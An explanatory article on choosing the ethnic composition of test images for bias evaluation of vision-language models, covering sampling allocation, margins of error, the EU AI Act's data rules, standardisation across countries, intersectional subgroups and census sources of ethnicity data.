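# Matching the people in AI test images to a country's ethnic makeup

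## What it means for a test set to represent a country, and why developers want it

Before a company releases a model that describes photographs in a particular country, someone has to choose the people who appear in its test images. The model might be used in an app that tells blind users what is in front of them, or in a tool that captions a newspaper archive. If nearly everyone in the test images belongs to the country's largest ethnic group, a good score is weak evidence about how the model describes everyone else. The developer could match each ethnic group's share of the images to its share of the population, give every group the same number of images, or use whatever photographs are available. People call all of these sets "representative", often meaning different things.

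### How a bias test runs

A vision-language model takes images and text together. Some of these models write a reply to a user's photograph and question. Others give a similarity score for how well a caption fits a picture, so a tester can offer several captions and see which one scores highest. A test set is a fixed collection of images that testers use to measure a model but don't use to train it.

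To test the photo-describing model for bias, a tester could gather photographs of people at work and record each person's ethnic group and actual occupation. The tester then asks the model the same question about every photograph, such as "What is this person's job?", marks each answer right or wrong, and sorts the answers by group. If the model gets 95% of occupations right for one group and 60% for another, each figure is a subgroup result, a score for one group alone. Reporting such scores side by side is called disaggregated evaluation.

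Testers can compare groups on more than accuracy. They could count how often the model calls a surgeon a nurse, or brings up ethnicity when the question did not ask for it. With similarity scores, they can check whether "a photo of a cleaner" scores higher than "a photo of a doctor" more often for one group than for another. All of these comparisons depend on the photographs. If one group's pictures are darker or show more obscure jobs, a gap in the results may have nothing to do with ethnicity.

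The make-up of the test set matters as soon as the tester averages over groups. Suppose group *g* supplies a share *p* of the images and has a subgroup result *s*. The overall score is then the sum of *p* × *s* over all groups. An invented country with four ethnic groups and a test set of 1,000 images shows how much depends on *p*:

| Group | Share of population | Images, proportional composition | Images, equal composition | Model's accuracy |
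|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 800 | 250 | 95% |
| B | 15% | 150 | 250 | 90% |
| C | 4% | 40 | 250 | 80% |
| D | 1% | 10 | 250 | 60% |
| **Overall score** | | **93.3%** | **81.3%** | |

In a proportional composition, each group's share of the images equals its share of the target population, the people the tester wants to draw a conclusion about. The population shares to match, listed here in the second column, are called the reference distribution. In an equal composition, every group has the same number of images.

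The model and its subgroup results are the same in both columns. The 93.3% estimates how often the model would be right about a resident picked at random. The 81.3% counts all four groups equally and doesn't describe any actual population. A tester who has all four subgroup results from the equal set can calculate a population figure by averaging them, weighted by each group's share of the population. Statisticians call this reweighting. Calculating the equal-weight figure from the representative set is harder, because its ten images of group D give only a very rough result for that group.

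### What people mean by "representative"

Early social surveys often studied a typical case, such as one family that stood for the average. In *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, Chasalow and Levy (2021) explain that governments later needed to know how people's circumstances varied, because economic crises had become too large for local charity to handle and officials had to distribute aid nationally.

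Choosing a typical case also tends to leave minorities out. Chasalow and Levy's example is *Middletown*, a bestselling 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana, by Helen and Robert Lynd. The Lynds wanted a city "as representative as possible of contemporary American life". They chose one with few Black and foreign-born residents, admitted that this was unusual for an industrial city, and then excluded the Black residents from their results. A test set built from photographs of "typical" citizens would leave minorities out in the same way.

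The idea of a miniature came from Anders Nicolai Kiaer, a Norwegian statistician who proposed representative sampling to the International Statistical Institute in 1895. Some of his colleagues thought it dangerous to replace a full count with a calculation. Kiaer responded with experiments that he presented as evidence that a sample could be an "approximate miniature" of the population, with its variation and extremes as well as its averages. For one sample, he used census data to decide how many people to survey in each county, then chose districts to reflect the country's main industries and geography. Surveyors later collected extra data where the sample's proportions, such as those of occupations, did not match the population's. A developer who fills a test set according to census shares does much the same with photographs.

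A sample meant to be a miniature of a country is only known to match it on the characteristics someone has checked. Kiaer hoped that a sample that matched on known characteristics would also match on unknown ones, but Chasalow and Levy point out that a sample can't match on everything, because it would have to match on every combination of characteristics. A set of test images can match a country's ethnic shares exactly and still show one group only in villages, or only as old men.

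By 1926 the Institute had endorsed both random selection and deliberate selection to match known figures. A 1934 paper by the statistician Jerzy Neyman helped settle the matter in favour of random selection, and it used "representative" to describe the method rather than the sample. In the theory that grew from this work, a method can be representative even if it picks members of a small group far more often than their numbers warrant, as long as everyone's chance of selection is known and used to weight the results.

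Photographs rarely meet that condition. Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues (2023), in *Representation in AI Evaluations*, reviewed 32 papers from the 2022 datasets track of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. About a third of the papers built on or combined existing datasets, and 31% collected data from the web. Only three papers explicitly considered groups of people when constructing the data. Nobody knows the chance that a given citizen's picture ends up in a collection scraped from the web. A developer who reweights such a collection by ethnic group assumes that the pictures within each group are a fair sample of that group. If they are not, the weights cannot correct the bias within the group.

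Coverage asks for less than a miniature in one way and more in another. Every relevant group has to appear, but the proportions need not match the population's. Machine-learning researchers appeal to coverage more than to the miniature, as Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, found when they read the papers that introduced new datasets at two 2021 conferences, NeurIPS and the computer-vision conference ICCV. They recorded every sense in which each paper presented its data as representative or unrepresentative, so one paper can count several times:

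| Sense of "representative" | NeurIPS 2021 (108 papers) | ICCV 2021 (32 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Covers the variety in the population | 61% | 84% |
| Miniature of the population | 14% | 31% |
| Typical or ideal examples | 13% | 13% |
| Selection favoured nobody (or, more often, an admission that it did) | 38% | 22% |
| A sampling method that the paper describes | 100% | 94% |
| Bare claim with no support | 9% | 6% |

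These figures are based on how researchers described their data and do not show whether the descriptions were accurate. Many of the datasets also do not involve people, and one of the "miniatures" is a set of animal pictures with fewer images of rarer families. Still, the preference is clear, so the word "representative" in a computer-vision paper does not necessarily mean that the researchers checked their data against a census.

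Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard also propose ways to measure the two aims. A miniature is good when its distribution is a small distance from the population's. For coverage they suggest, among other measures, Shannon entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, which is highest when all groups are the same size. In the invented country above, the proportional set has an entropy of 0.64 (with natural logarithms) and the equal set has 1.39, the maximum for four groups. But only the proportional set has zero distance from the population. No set can be best on both measures unless the country's groups are equal in size.

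The conflict has practical effects, at least in training. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard trained models to predict income from Californian census data, using samples of equal size. One sample drawn for coverage gave a smaller disparity between predictions for White and Native American people than the miniature did (0.16 against 0.24), but a larger overall error (0.83 against 0.79). They varied only the training data, so the experiment does not measure how changing the composition of a bias test affects its results.

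A test set that represents each group equally can also be called representative. In *Actionable Auditing*, a study of commercial AI products, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) called a test set "user-representative" if it has "equal representation of each distinct subgroup of the user population", whatever percentage of users each subgroup makes up. They wanted to find out whether a system works equally well for everyone, and for that purpose a subgroup's size doesn't matter. Chasalow and Levy note the awkward result that a set can be representative in this sense because it is out of proportion to the user population.

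Bergman and colleagues object to the word "user". The user of a face-recognition system may be a police officer, while its errors hurt the people in the photographs. With the photo-describing app, a blind user asks the question and the app misdescribes a stranger in the street. Bergman and colleagues also want enough material from each group to show the variety within it. Some groups will need more than others, so they see no need for equal numbers.

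### Why match the population at all

The most practical reason for wanting a representative test set is to predict how often the model will be wrong in use. This requires test images that resemble the images the model will receive. Machine learning practitioners commonly assume that they do, but the statistician David Hand, whom Chasalow and Levy quote, thought the assumption "perhaps more often incorrect than correct".

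Census shares only approximate the mix of people in the pictures the app receives, which depends on who photographs whom. Those pictures will include tourists and celebrities who aren't counted in a census of residents, and if the app becomes popular in one region first, they will mostly show people from that region. Before release, when the developer has no record of incoming pictures, the national population is a reasonable guess. After release, the incoming pictures are better evidence, at least where the developer may lawfully look at them.

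A second motive is to make sure that the test set includes minorities. Bergman and colleagues imagine a model that reads street signs and is meant for release in the United States, Indonesia, Japan and the United Kingdom. If all the test images come from the United States, the developer cannot show that the model works in the other three countries, even where the signs follow the same standard. Likewise, the developer cannot show that a model works for ethnic groups missing from the test set, and nobody is likely to fix a failure that no test reveals. Matching the population guards against leaving a group out entirely, provided that the set is large enough to include an image of the smallest group. In a set of 1,000 images, the proportional share of a group that makes up 0.03% of the population would be less than one image.

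But this is a better argument for including every group than for including them in proportion. Bergman and colleagues argue that in a sample that mirrors the population, the majority dominates the average, and the minority examples may be too few for a reliable result or too alike to show how the group varies. Their example is a detector of hate speech in Portuguese. If Portugal had ten times as many distinct hateful expressions as Brazil, a good test might need ten times as many examples from Portugal, although far more people live in Brazil. For photographs, the equivalent would be a small group whose dress and occupations vary widely. Not every group wants to be included, either. Chasalow and Levy mention a 2019 workshop called "Please Don't Include Us", which addressed the concern that better data about people can also make it easier to watch them.

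Matching a test set to a country's ethnic makeup also appeals to the public. A journalist or a minority organisation can compare the set's ethnic shares with the census without knowing any statistics, and a set that "looks like the country" seems fair in the way that a jury or a parliament can. George Gallup used this appeal to sell opinion polls to Americans in the 1930s and 1940s, presenting his samples as miniature electorates that restored the "voice of the common man".

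Gallup's early polls are also a warning, because he chose respondents much as a developer might choose images for a test set. He set target proportions for the main groups in the population and sent interviewers to find people who fitted them. According to the historian Sarah Igo, whose work Chasalow and Levy draw on, the polls still undersampled African Americans, immigrants, women and poorer people, partly because these groups did not match the pollsters' idea of a likely voter. Chasalow and Levy add that being represented in a sample gives people no control over how others use the data. A company can match its test set to the census exactly without asking any of the groups whether they want the product.

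### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

European Union law gives some developers a further reason. Article 10 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, sets rules for the training, validation and testing data of high-risk AI systems. Its third paragraph requires the data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and as complete and free of errors as possible for the system's intended purpose. The data must also have "appropriate statistical properties", including, where applicable, for the people or groups on whom the developer intends the system to be used. The country of use matters under the fourth paragraph, which requires data sets to take account of the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of use, so far as the intended purpose requires.

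Neither paragraph mentions ethnic shares or a census, and neither defines "representative". A developer could defend a proportional set as sufficiently representative of the people the system will affect. A developer could also defend an equal set, because the second paragraph requires developers to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and they need enough images of small groups to do that. Under the third paragraph, data sets can meet the standard in combination, so a developer could also keep one set of each kind.

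The EU amended the Act in 2026 but did not change this wording. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows no changes to the third and fourth paragraphs. The amending regulation is dated 8 July 2026, and AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page from the Slovenian regulator, gives its date of entry into force as 27 July.

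The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) did change the timetable. Article 10 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include systems that sort people into categories by their biometric data, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. As of December 2026, no developer has to comply with Article 10 yet. The developer of an ordinary photo-describing app would probably never have to, since describing pictures does not by itself make a system high-risk.

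The amendment also affects whether a developer may record ethnicity. EU data-protection law treats ethnic origin as a special category of personal data and restricts its use. The old fifth paragraph of Article 10 let providers of high-risk systems process such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the amendment replaces that paragraph with a new Article 4a, which extends the permission to providers of other AI systems and models and to the organisations that deploy them. The makers of the photo-describing app could therefore rely on it, but only if the processing is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They would also have to delete the ethnic data once they had corrected the bias or its retention period had ended, whichever came first, which makes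 it difficult to keep a labelled test set for the next version of the model.

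## What sampling theory says about proportional and equal group sizes

Testers usually want a bias test to measure the model's error rate for the whole country and for each ethnic group. When the number of images is limited, the mix of groups that gives the most precise national figure gives very imprecise figures for the small groups. Survey statisticians know this problem well, because governments want one survey to produce figures for the nation and for every region.

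In another invented country, 70% of people belong to group A, 20% to B, 8% to C and 2% to D. A photo-describing model gets the person's occupation wrong in 5% of photographs of group A, 10% for B, 15% for C and 30% for D. The tester doesn't know these rates and has 1,000 images to estimate them.

The national error rate is the average of the four rates, weighted by population share:

0.70 × 5% + 0.20 × 10% + 0.08 × 15% + 0.02 × 30% = 7.3%

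In an equal set, with 250 images of each group, the plain average is (5% + 10% + 15% + 30%) / 4 = 15%, about twice the national rate.

### Margins of error

A measured error rate depends partly on which images happened to end up in the test set. If the true rate is *e* and the tester has *n* images, the standard error of the measured rate is

√( *e* (1 − *e*) / *n* )

The measured rate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time, and this distance is the 95% margin of error. The formula assumes a random sample of the group's photographs, so the margin does not account for bias in how they were collected.

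A proportional set has only 20 images of group D. The standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 20), or 10.2 percentage points, and the margin is 20 points. With 250 images, the margin falls to about 6 points.

| | True error rate | Images, proportional | Margin (points) | Images, equal | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 700 | ±1.6 | 250 | ±2.7 |
| B | 10% | 200 | ±4.2 | 250 | ±3.7 |
| C | 15% | 80 | ±7.8 | 250 | ±4.4 |
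| D | 30% | 20 | ±20.1 | 250 | ±5.7 |
| Country | 7.3% | 1,000 | ±1.6 | 1,000, reweighted | ±2.1 |

With the proportional set, the tester could easily measure an error rate of 15% or 45% for group D. About one time in nine, the model would make three or fewer errors on group D's 20 images, so the group would seem to fare no worse than group C really does.

The margins matter even more when the tester compares groups, because the gap between two results includes the uncertainty of both. The standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. The true gap between D and C is 15 points. In the proportional set, the margin of error for that gap is 22 points, so the tester couldn't rule out that the model does equally well on both groups. In the equal set, the margin is 7 points, small enough for the tester to detect the gap. A proportional set would need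 12,500 images to include 250 of group D.

The equal set can still produce a national figure through reweighting, where *w* is a group's population share and *e* its measured error rate:

national rate = Σ *w* *e*

standard error = √( Σ *w*² *e* (1 − *e*) / *n* )

The reweighted national rate from the equal set has a margin of error of 2.1 points, compared with 1.6 for the proportional set. Nearly all of the lost precision comes from group A, which makes up 70% of the population but has only a quarter of the images. Group A accounts for 84% of the variance (the square of the standard error) of the reweighted rate, while group D accounts for 0.3%. Moving from proportional to equal composition widens the margin on the national rate by half a point and narrows the margin on group D by 14 points. Most people looking for bias would accept that trade, but someone who only wanted to know the national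 rate would have no reason to.

### Group sizes in between

Survey designers also have to choose between proportional and equal group sizes. In *Overview of sample design issues for household surveys*, a chapter of a United Nations handbook, Yansaneh recommends equal sample sizes when a survey has to be equally precise for every group, and proportional sizes for most national estimates. When a survey has to serve both purposes and the groups differ greatly in size, Yansaneh advises a compromise between the two.

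Proportional sizes are not quite the best even for the national rate. Jerzy Neyman's 1934 paper on random selection also gave a formula for the group sizes that make a national estimate as precise as possible. For a test of *N* images, each group should get

*n* = *N* × *w* *S* / Σ *w* *S*

where *S* is the standard deviation of the results within the group. For answers that are either right or wrong, *S* is √(*e* (1 − *e*)), which is highest when the model is wrong half the time. A group thus gets more images if it is large or if the model's results on it are unpredictable. In the example, Neyman allocation gives group D 37 images instead of 20.

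The table compares five ways of dividing the 1,000 images:

| Allocation | A | B | C | D | Margin for D (points) | National margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 700 | 200 | 80 | 20 | ±20.1 | ±1.59 |
| Neyman | 609 | 240 | 114 | 37 | ±14.8 | ±1.55 |
| Half equal, half proportional | 475 | 225 | 165 | 135 | ±7.7 | ±1.65 |
| Kish's compromise | 471 | 203 | 167 | 159 | ±7.1 | ±1.67 |
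| Equal | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | ±5.7 | ±2.07 |

Neyman allocation improves the national margin by only 0.04 points. *Stratification*, a textbook chapter on survey sampling, reports that the gain is generally small and that statisticians more often use proportional sizes. The best sizes also depend on what the tester measures, so a division that suits errors about occupation may not suit a count of how often the model brings up ethnicity. A version of the formula accounts for cost by dividing each group's *wS* by the square root of its cost per image. If photographs of group D cost four times as much as the others, its share relative to theirs would halve.

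Another difficulty is that *S* depends on the error rates the test is meant to measure. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which compares ways of choosing a model's answers for people to check, describes Neyman allocation as an "oracle" method that nobody can apply directly. Some researchers estimate *S* during sampling. *TS-Neyman* (2026) proposes an algorithm that starts with a rough estimate of each group's variation, uses it to choose which group to sample next, and updates it after each result. Others predict the variation from automatic scores before anyone labels an answer. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) tried this and found that it could improve or worsen the estimates. On one dataset of human preferences, it reduced the mean squared error by 3% or 7%, depending on which model supplied the scores.

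These methods suit a tester who is checking one model. But a photo collection is usually used to test many models over several years, and group sizes that are ideal for one model's errors won't be ideal for the next model's. This is a good reason to prefer a simple compromise that doesn't require knowing the error rates.

The half-and-half row of the table is one such compromise, which *Stratification* calls balanced allocation. Another, which Yansaneh credits to the statistician Leslie Kish, makes each group's size proportional to √(*w*² + 1/*H*²), where *H* is the number of groups. For a very small group, *w*² is close to zero, and the 1/*H*² term keeps its sample from shrinking much further. Both compromises keep the national margin within 0.1 points of the proportional set's and cut the margin for group D by more than half.

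A tester who can choose the size of the test set could instead start from the precision needed. *On sample allocation for efficient domain estimation*, a paper published by Statistics Canada, describes a method for finding the smallest total sample that is precise enough for each group and for the whole population. If the tester wants a margin of at most 6 points for every group and 1.6 points for the country, the error rates above imply that 1,112 images would be enough: 538 of A, 212 of B, 137 of C and 225 of D. So with 112 extra images, the tester could get nearly the national precision of the proportional set and nearly the group precision of the equal set, if they could guess the error rates well enough in advance.

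### Comparing scores between countries

Suppose the developer releases the same model in a neighbouring country, where the four groups make up 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the population. The model's error rate for each group stays the same, but with proportional test sets its overall error rate is 7.3% in the first country and 11.0% in the neighbouring one. Both figures are correct, and people in the neighbouring country will see more errors. But a reader who saw only the overall rates might conclude that the model had trouble with something about that country, such as its workplaces or uniforms, when only the mix of people differs.

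Epidemiologists face this problem when they compare death rates. HealthKnowledge, a learning resource on public health, gives the example of two countries with 10.5 and 7 deaths per 1,000 person-years. The country with the lower overall rate has the higher death rate in every age group. Its overall rate is lower only because its population is much younger.

The usual remedy is direct standardisation. IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, defines an age-standardised rate as the rate a population would have if it kept its observed rate at each age but had the age composition of a reference population. In a bias test, the tester weights each country's subgroup results by the same set of ethnic shares. Averaging the two countries' shares gives 55%, 25%, 14% and 6%, and with these weights the model's error rate is 9.15% in both countries. With equal weights it is 15% in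 both, so testers who use equal group sizes in every country have in effect already standardised their results.

Standardising can also reverse a comparison. If the model's error rate for every group were one percentage point lower in the neighbouring country than in the first, its national error rate there would be 10.0%, still well above the first country's 7.3%. The standardised rates would be 8.15% for the neighbouring country and 9.15% for the first, so the country where the model is more accurate would correctly have the lower rate.

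The choice of weights matters more when a tester compares two models. Suppose a rival model is wrong on 7% of images of group A, 10% of B, 13% of C and 20% of D. With the first country's population shares, the rival's error rate is 8.3%, compared with 7.3% for the original model. With equal weights, the rival does better, with an error rate of 12.5% compared with 15%. Both rankings are correct, because the rival is worse for most people but much better for the smallest group. A single error rate doesn't show this, whichever weights the tester chooses.

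Epidemiologists can agree on a standard more easily because age means the same thing in every country. For cancer rates, IARC uses a world standard population originally based on pooled figures from 46 countries. Ethnic categories differ between national censuses, so standardising by ethnicity only works for groups that the countries being compared define similarly.

### Measuring the distance from a reference distribution

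A tester may also want a single number for how far a test set departs from the population. A common choice is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's share of the images, *p*, and its share of the population, *w*:

½ Σ |*p* − *w*|

For the equal set in the first country, the differences are 45, 5, 17 and 23 points. They add up to 90 points, and the distance is half of that, or 0.45. To match the population, the tester would have to replace 45% of the images, all from groups B, C and D, with images of group A. For the half-and-half set, the distance is 0.225.

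The total variation distance between two compositions also limits how much their overall scores can differ. The limit is that distance multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest subgroup results. In the example, the limit is 0.45 × 25, or about 11 points, and the actual difference is 7.7 points. If the model were equally accurate on every group, the composition would not affect the score.

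Total variation distance only takes account of the groups that someone has listed. A test set could match the country's ethnic shares exactly, and be half men and half women, while all 80 pictures of group C showed men. Oesterling, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation in Retrieval*, propose a measure that can detect this. They designed it for the results of image searches, but it applies equally well to a test set. The tester first chooses a family of statistics *c*, each of which assigns a number to a picture, such as 1 for a woman of group C and 0 for anyone else. Multi-group proportional representation is then the largest gap over the whole family:

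max over *c* of | average of *c* in the images − average of *c* in the reference population |

If the family contains only ethnicity and gender separately, the gap for the set without women of group C is zero. If it contains each combination of the two, the gap is 0.04, because women of group C make up 4% of the population (assuming equal numbers of men and women) and none of the images. With a family that covers every possible merger of the four ethnic groups, the measure is the same as total variation distance. (Oesterling and colleagues score membership as 1 or −1 rather than 1 or 0, which doubles the gaps.)

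The result therefore depends on which statistics the tester includes. Oesterling and colleagues wrote a search algorithm that keeps the measure low and tested it by searching UTKFace, a collection of face images, for ten occupations. An ordinary search returned 68% men. The new algorithm, aiming at equal representation, returned exactly 50% men and 20% from each of five racial categories. But the ten combinations of race and gender ranged from 7% of the results (Asian women) to 13% (Asian men), when an even split would have been 10%. The main experiments used linear statistics, which can add up separate labels for race and gender but can't single out a combination of them.

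The measure also needs a reference population. A tester checking two or three traits can take the shares from a census, but a more complex family of statistics requires a sample of individuals. Oesterling and colleagues give a formula for the size of this sample. For a fairly simple family, with a VC dimension (a standard measure of complexity) of 5, measuring the gap to within five percentage points with 95% confidence would take about 16,400 people. They call the formula conservative, so a smaller sample may be enough. The reference in their experiments on proportional representation was FairFace, a set of face images that its makers balanced across race, gender and age. The experiments therefore show that the algorithm can match a reference, but they did not test it against any country's population.

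A country's residents are not always the right population to match. Oesterling and colleagues cite a 2015 study that compared image results with the people who held the job. It found women in only 10% of Google's top 100 image results for "CEO", although 28% of chief executives in the United States were women. A tester who gathers photographs of surgeons, for example, has to decide whether each ethnic group's share of the photographs should match its share of surgeons or its share of the country's population.

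### Intersectional groups

Each extra trait multiplies the number of groups. Splitting four ethnic groups by two genders and four age bands produces 32 intersectional groups, each defined by a combination of ethnicity, gender and age. In the proportional set of 1,000 images, group D's 20 images would be split among eight of these groups, with two or three images in each. In the equal set, each of the 32 groups would have about 31 images.

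In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) found the same problem in a much larger set. They tested a model that predicts which diabetes patients will soon return to hospital. Their sample of 5,000 patients included 2,689 women, 620 of them over 80, but only six Hispanic women over 80. Eight of the 32 groups had fewer than ten patients. With six patients and a true error rate of 30%, the margin of error would be about 37 percentage points. Margins widen in the same way for photo collections such as FHIBE, Sony AI's set of pictures of consenting volunteers, when a tester combines several traits.

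Testers often leave such small groups out or merge them into a category called "other", so a model's failures on them go unnoticed. Herlihy and colleagues instead borrow information from related groups. A result for Hispanic women over 80 can draw on data on Hispanic patients, women and people over 80.

Their method, structured regression, starts with the measured result for every intersectional group. It then fits a prediction for each group that consists of a common baseline plus adjustments for ethnicity, gender, age and the exact combination of the three. The prediction can also include other facts that might explain the results, such as how often the patients had been in hospital. The fitting procedure chooses the adjustments that minimise

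Σ (predicted result − measured result)² / *σ*² + *λ* Σ |adjustment|

where *σ*² is the variance of the measured result. Dividing by it gives small groups, whose results are noisy, less influence. The penalty *λ* controls how much the method borrows. If *λ* is zero, the predictions equal the measured results. If it is very large, every group gets the same prediction. Herlihy and colleagues choose *λ* by cross-validation, which means hiding part of the data repeatedly and seeing which value best predicts the hidden part.

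To test this, they treated 73,988 hospital admissions as the entire population, which gave them the true figure for every group. They drew 20 samples of 5,000 and compared the estimates with the true figures. Structured regression was much more accurate than the ordinary subgroup results, especially for groups with 25 patients or fewer. Two older statistical methods that also pull noisy results towards the average were about as accurate. But structured regression has an established way to calculate confidence intervals, and these were up to 20% narrower than the ordinary ones while still containing the true value about as often as they should.

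Borrowing pulls extreme results towards the average, which is a drawback in a bias test because the tester is looking for extremes. When Herlihy and colleagues applied the method to speech recognition, it lowered the estimated error rate for Black men, who had the highest, and raised it for white women, who had the lowest. If a model fails on one small group for a reason that affects no related group, a handful of images may not be enough to counteract this effect. Structured regression makes better use of a small sample, but a tester who suspects such a failure needs more pictures of that group. Herlihy and colleagues tried the method only on hospital records and speech, so its accuracy on image data is an open question.

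The speech data also show how counting recordings or images instead of people can mislead. The 4,282 recordings come from only 105 speakers. When Herlihy and colleagues treated every recording as independent, they found evidence of errors specific to combinations of race and gender, beyond the separate effects of each. After they averaged each speaker's recordings, only the separate effects remained.

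Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance. Yansaneh gives it as 1 + (*b* − 1)*ρ*, where *b* is the number of observations per cluster and *ρ* is how similar observations in the same cluster are. If the 250 images of group D showed 25 people ten times each, and *ρ* were 0.3, the design effect would be 3.7. The images would give about the same precision as 68 independent ones, and the margin of error would grow from 5.7 points to 10.9.

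### Gaps in perfectly representative data

Even with unlimited images, a gap between groups doesn't always mean the model handles them differently. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that the best possible model will usually have unequal subgroup results if the groups differ. Their examples come mainly from medicine, where unequal living conditions lead to different patterns of illness, so even a model that predicts illness as well as the data allow will be more accurate for some groups than for others.

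The same can happen with photographs. Suppose every picture in the invented country is either clear or ambiguous. In the clear ones, the occupation is obvious and the model is always right. The ambiguous ones show people in scrubs, half of them nurses and half dental assistants, with nothing to distinguish the two. The model always answers "nurse" for these and is wrong half the time, and no other model could do better. If 10% of group A's pictures are ambiguous, 20% of B's, 30% of C's and 60% of D's, the error rates are 5%, 10%, 15% and 30%, as before. Even if the test set matched the country perfectly, the 25-point gap between A and D would remain, although the model handles each kind of picture the same way whoever is in it.

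Pfohl and colleagues propose a controlled comparison to detect this. The tester picks a control variable that might explain the gap, such as image quality or, in this example, whether a picture is ambiguous. The tester then reweights the whole test set so that the control variable has the same distribution as in one group, and subtracts the reweighted error rate from that group's own rate. In group D, 60% of the pictures are ambiguous, so ambiguous pictures get 60% of the weight. The reweighted error rate is 30%, the same as D's, so the difference is zero and ambiguity explains the whole gap. A nonzero difference would mean that something else was involved.

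The right control depends on why the groups differ. If one group has more people in occupations that are hard to recognise, controlling for occupation can explain the gap, as long as the model doesn't use ethnicity in its answers. If people in the same occupation dress differently in different groups, controlling for occupation alone won't be enough. Pfohl and colleagues therefore want testers to state their causal assumptions before they interpret a gap.

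They tried the method on California census records, with models that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 and whether they had public health insurance. Differences in facts such as age and education explained much more of the gaps between racial and ethnic groups for income than for insurance. For insurance, adding race or ethnicity to the model's inputs improved its predictions for nearly every group, which suggests that the same facts were related to insurance coverage differently in different groups.

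With photographs, a tester has to choose particular features to control for. Controlling for everything in the picture would make the comparison uninformative, because a person's appearance often reveals their group. Reweighting the pictures to resemble those of group D would put most of the weight on group D's own pictures, so the difference would be close to zero however badly the model performed on that group.

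Selection bias is a further problem, and its effect depends on what influenced the selection. Suppose the agency supplying group D's pictures leaves out half of the ambiguous ones. Group D's measured error rate falls from 30% to 21%, and collecting more pictures from the same agency would make this figure more precise but not correct it. The controlled comparison still works because the model is wrong about half of the remaining ambiguous pictures, as it is for the other groups.

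Now suppose the agency leaves out half of the dental assistants in group D's ambiguous pictures and keeps all the nurses. The model, which always answers "nurse", is now wrong about only a third of the ambiguous pictures that remain in group D. The group's error rate falls to 18%, and in an otherwise proportional set the controlled comparison would suggest that the model does about eight points better on group D than one would expect from its ambiguous pictures. The tester can't discover the mistake from the test set, because the pictures that would reveal it are missing. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that both ordinary subgroup results and controlled comparisons may be invalid unless the tester knows, or is willing to assume, how the selection worked.

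They recommend using controlled comparisons alongside ordinary subgroup results, not instead of them, partly because a control can hide a poor model's flaws. Suppose that dental assistants wear a small badge that this model fails to detect but a better one would detect. If the better model were wrong about only 10% of the ambiguous pictures, it would cut group D's error rate from 30% to 6%. The controlled comparison for the existing model would still show a difference of zero.

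## National statistics on ethnicity as a target

The invented countries above came with exact population shares, but for a real country a developer has to find a reference distribution. The obvious source is the national census, though many countries don't ask about ethnicity in theirs. The others ask about anything from skin colour to a family's region of origin, so a developer who tests one model in several countries will struggle to find comparable groups.

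### How many countries ask

Censuses come in ten-year rounds, and the 2020 round ran from 2015 to 2024. In the 2000 round, 87 (63%) of the 138 national forms that researchers could obtain and read had a question about ethnicity, race, ancestry or indigenous status. The figure was 67% for the 2010 round, according to the United Nations Statistics Division's *Implementation of United Nations recommendations for population census topics* (2013). The Division's *Results from the Third UNSD Survey on the 2020 Round* (2025) gives 55% for the 2020 round.

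| Region | Forms with an ethnicity question, 2010 round | 2020 round |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 14 of 27 (52%) | 12 of 23 (52%) |
| Americas | 19 of 24 (79%) | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| Asia | 13 of 27 (48%) | 10 of 27 (37%) |
| Europe | 18 of 24 (75%) | 14 of 23 (61%) |
| Oceania | 19 of 22 (86%) | 11 of 13 (85%) |
| All | 83 of 124 (67%) | 57 of 103 (55%) |

The fall may not be real, because the two reviews cover different countries, and for some countries in the later one the UN's statisticians found only the housing form. Every form about individuals asked for age, so the eight of the 103 forms that didn't ask for it were not about individuals. Of the other 95, 60% had an ethnicity question.

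Some countries ask only about indigenous peoples. In the 2000 census round, Argentina asked whether anyone in the household belonged to an indigenous people or descended from one. A developer could have used the answers to set a quota for indigenous Argentines, but not to divide the remaining images among other ethnic groups.

The reviews also mostly leave out countries that compile their census from government registers instead of sending out a form. In the 2020 round, 12% of the countries that answered the UN's survey relied entirely on registers, and 24% plan to do so in the next round. Registers contain only what officials have already recorded, so a country whose registers omit ethnicity needs a separate survey to collect it.

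Where ethnicity data is missing, a developer might use religion or language instead. Both appear on more census forms in the 2020 round (70 and 65 of the 103), but how well they substitute for ethnicity depends on the country. In the United States, a quota for native English speakers would lump together most of the groups that a bias test is supposed to compare.

### What the questions measure

UN guidance accepts many concepts of ethnicity, including ancestry, identity, nationality, race, colour, tribe, language and religion. It recommends that people state their own group and be allowed to name more than one. In the 2010 census round, the United Nations Statistics Division found that 41 of the 83 countries that asked about ethnicity used some notion of an ethnic or cultural group, nine used race or skin colour, eight used nationality and two used geographic origin. The other 23 mixed these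 concepts.

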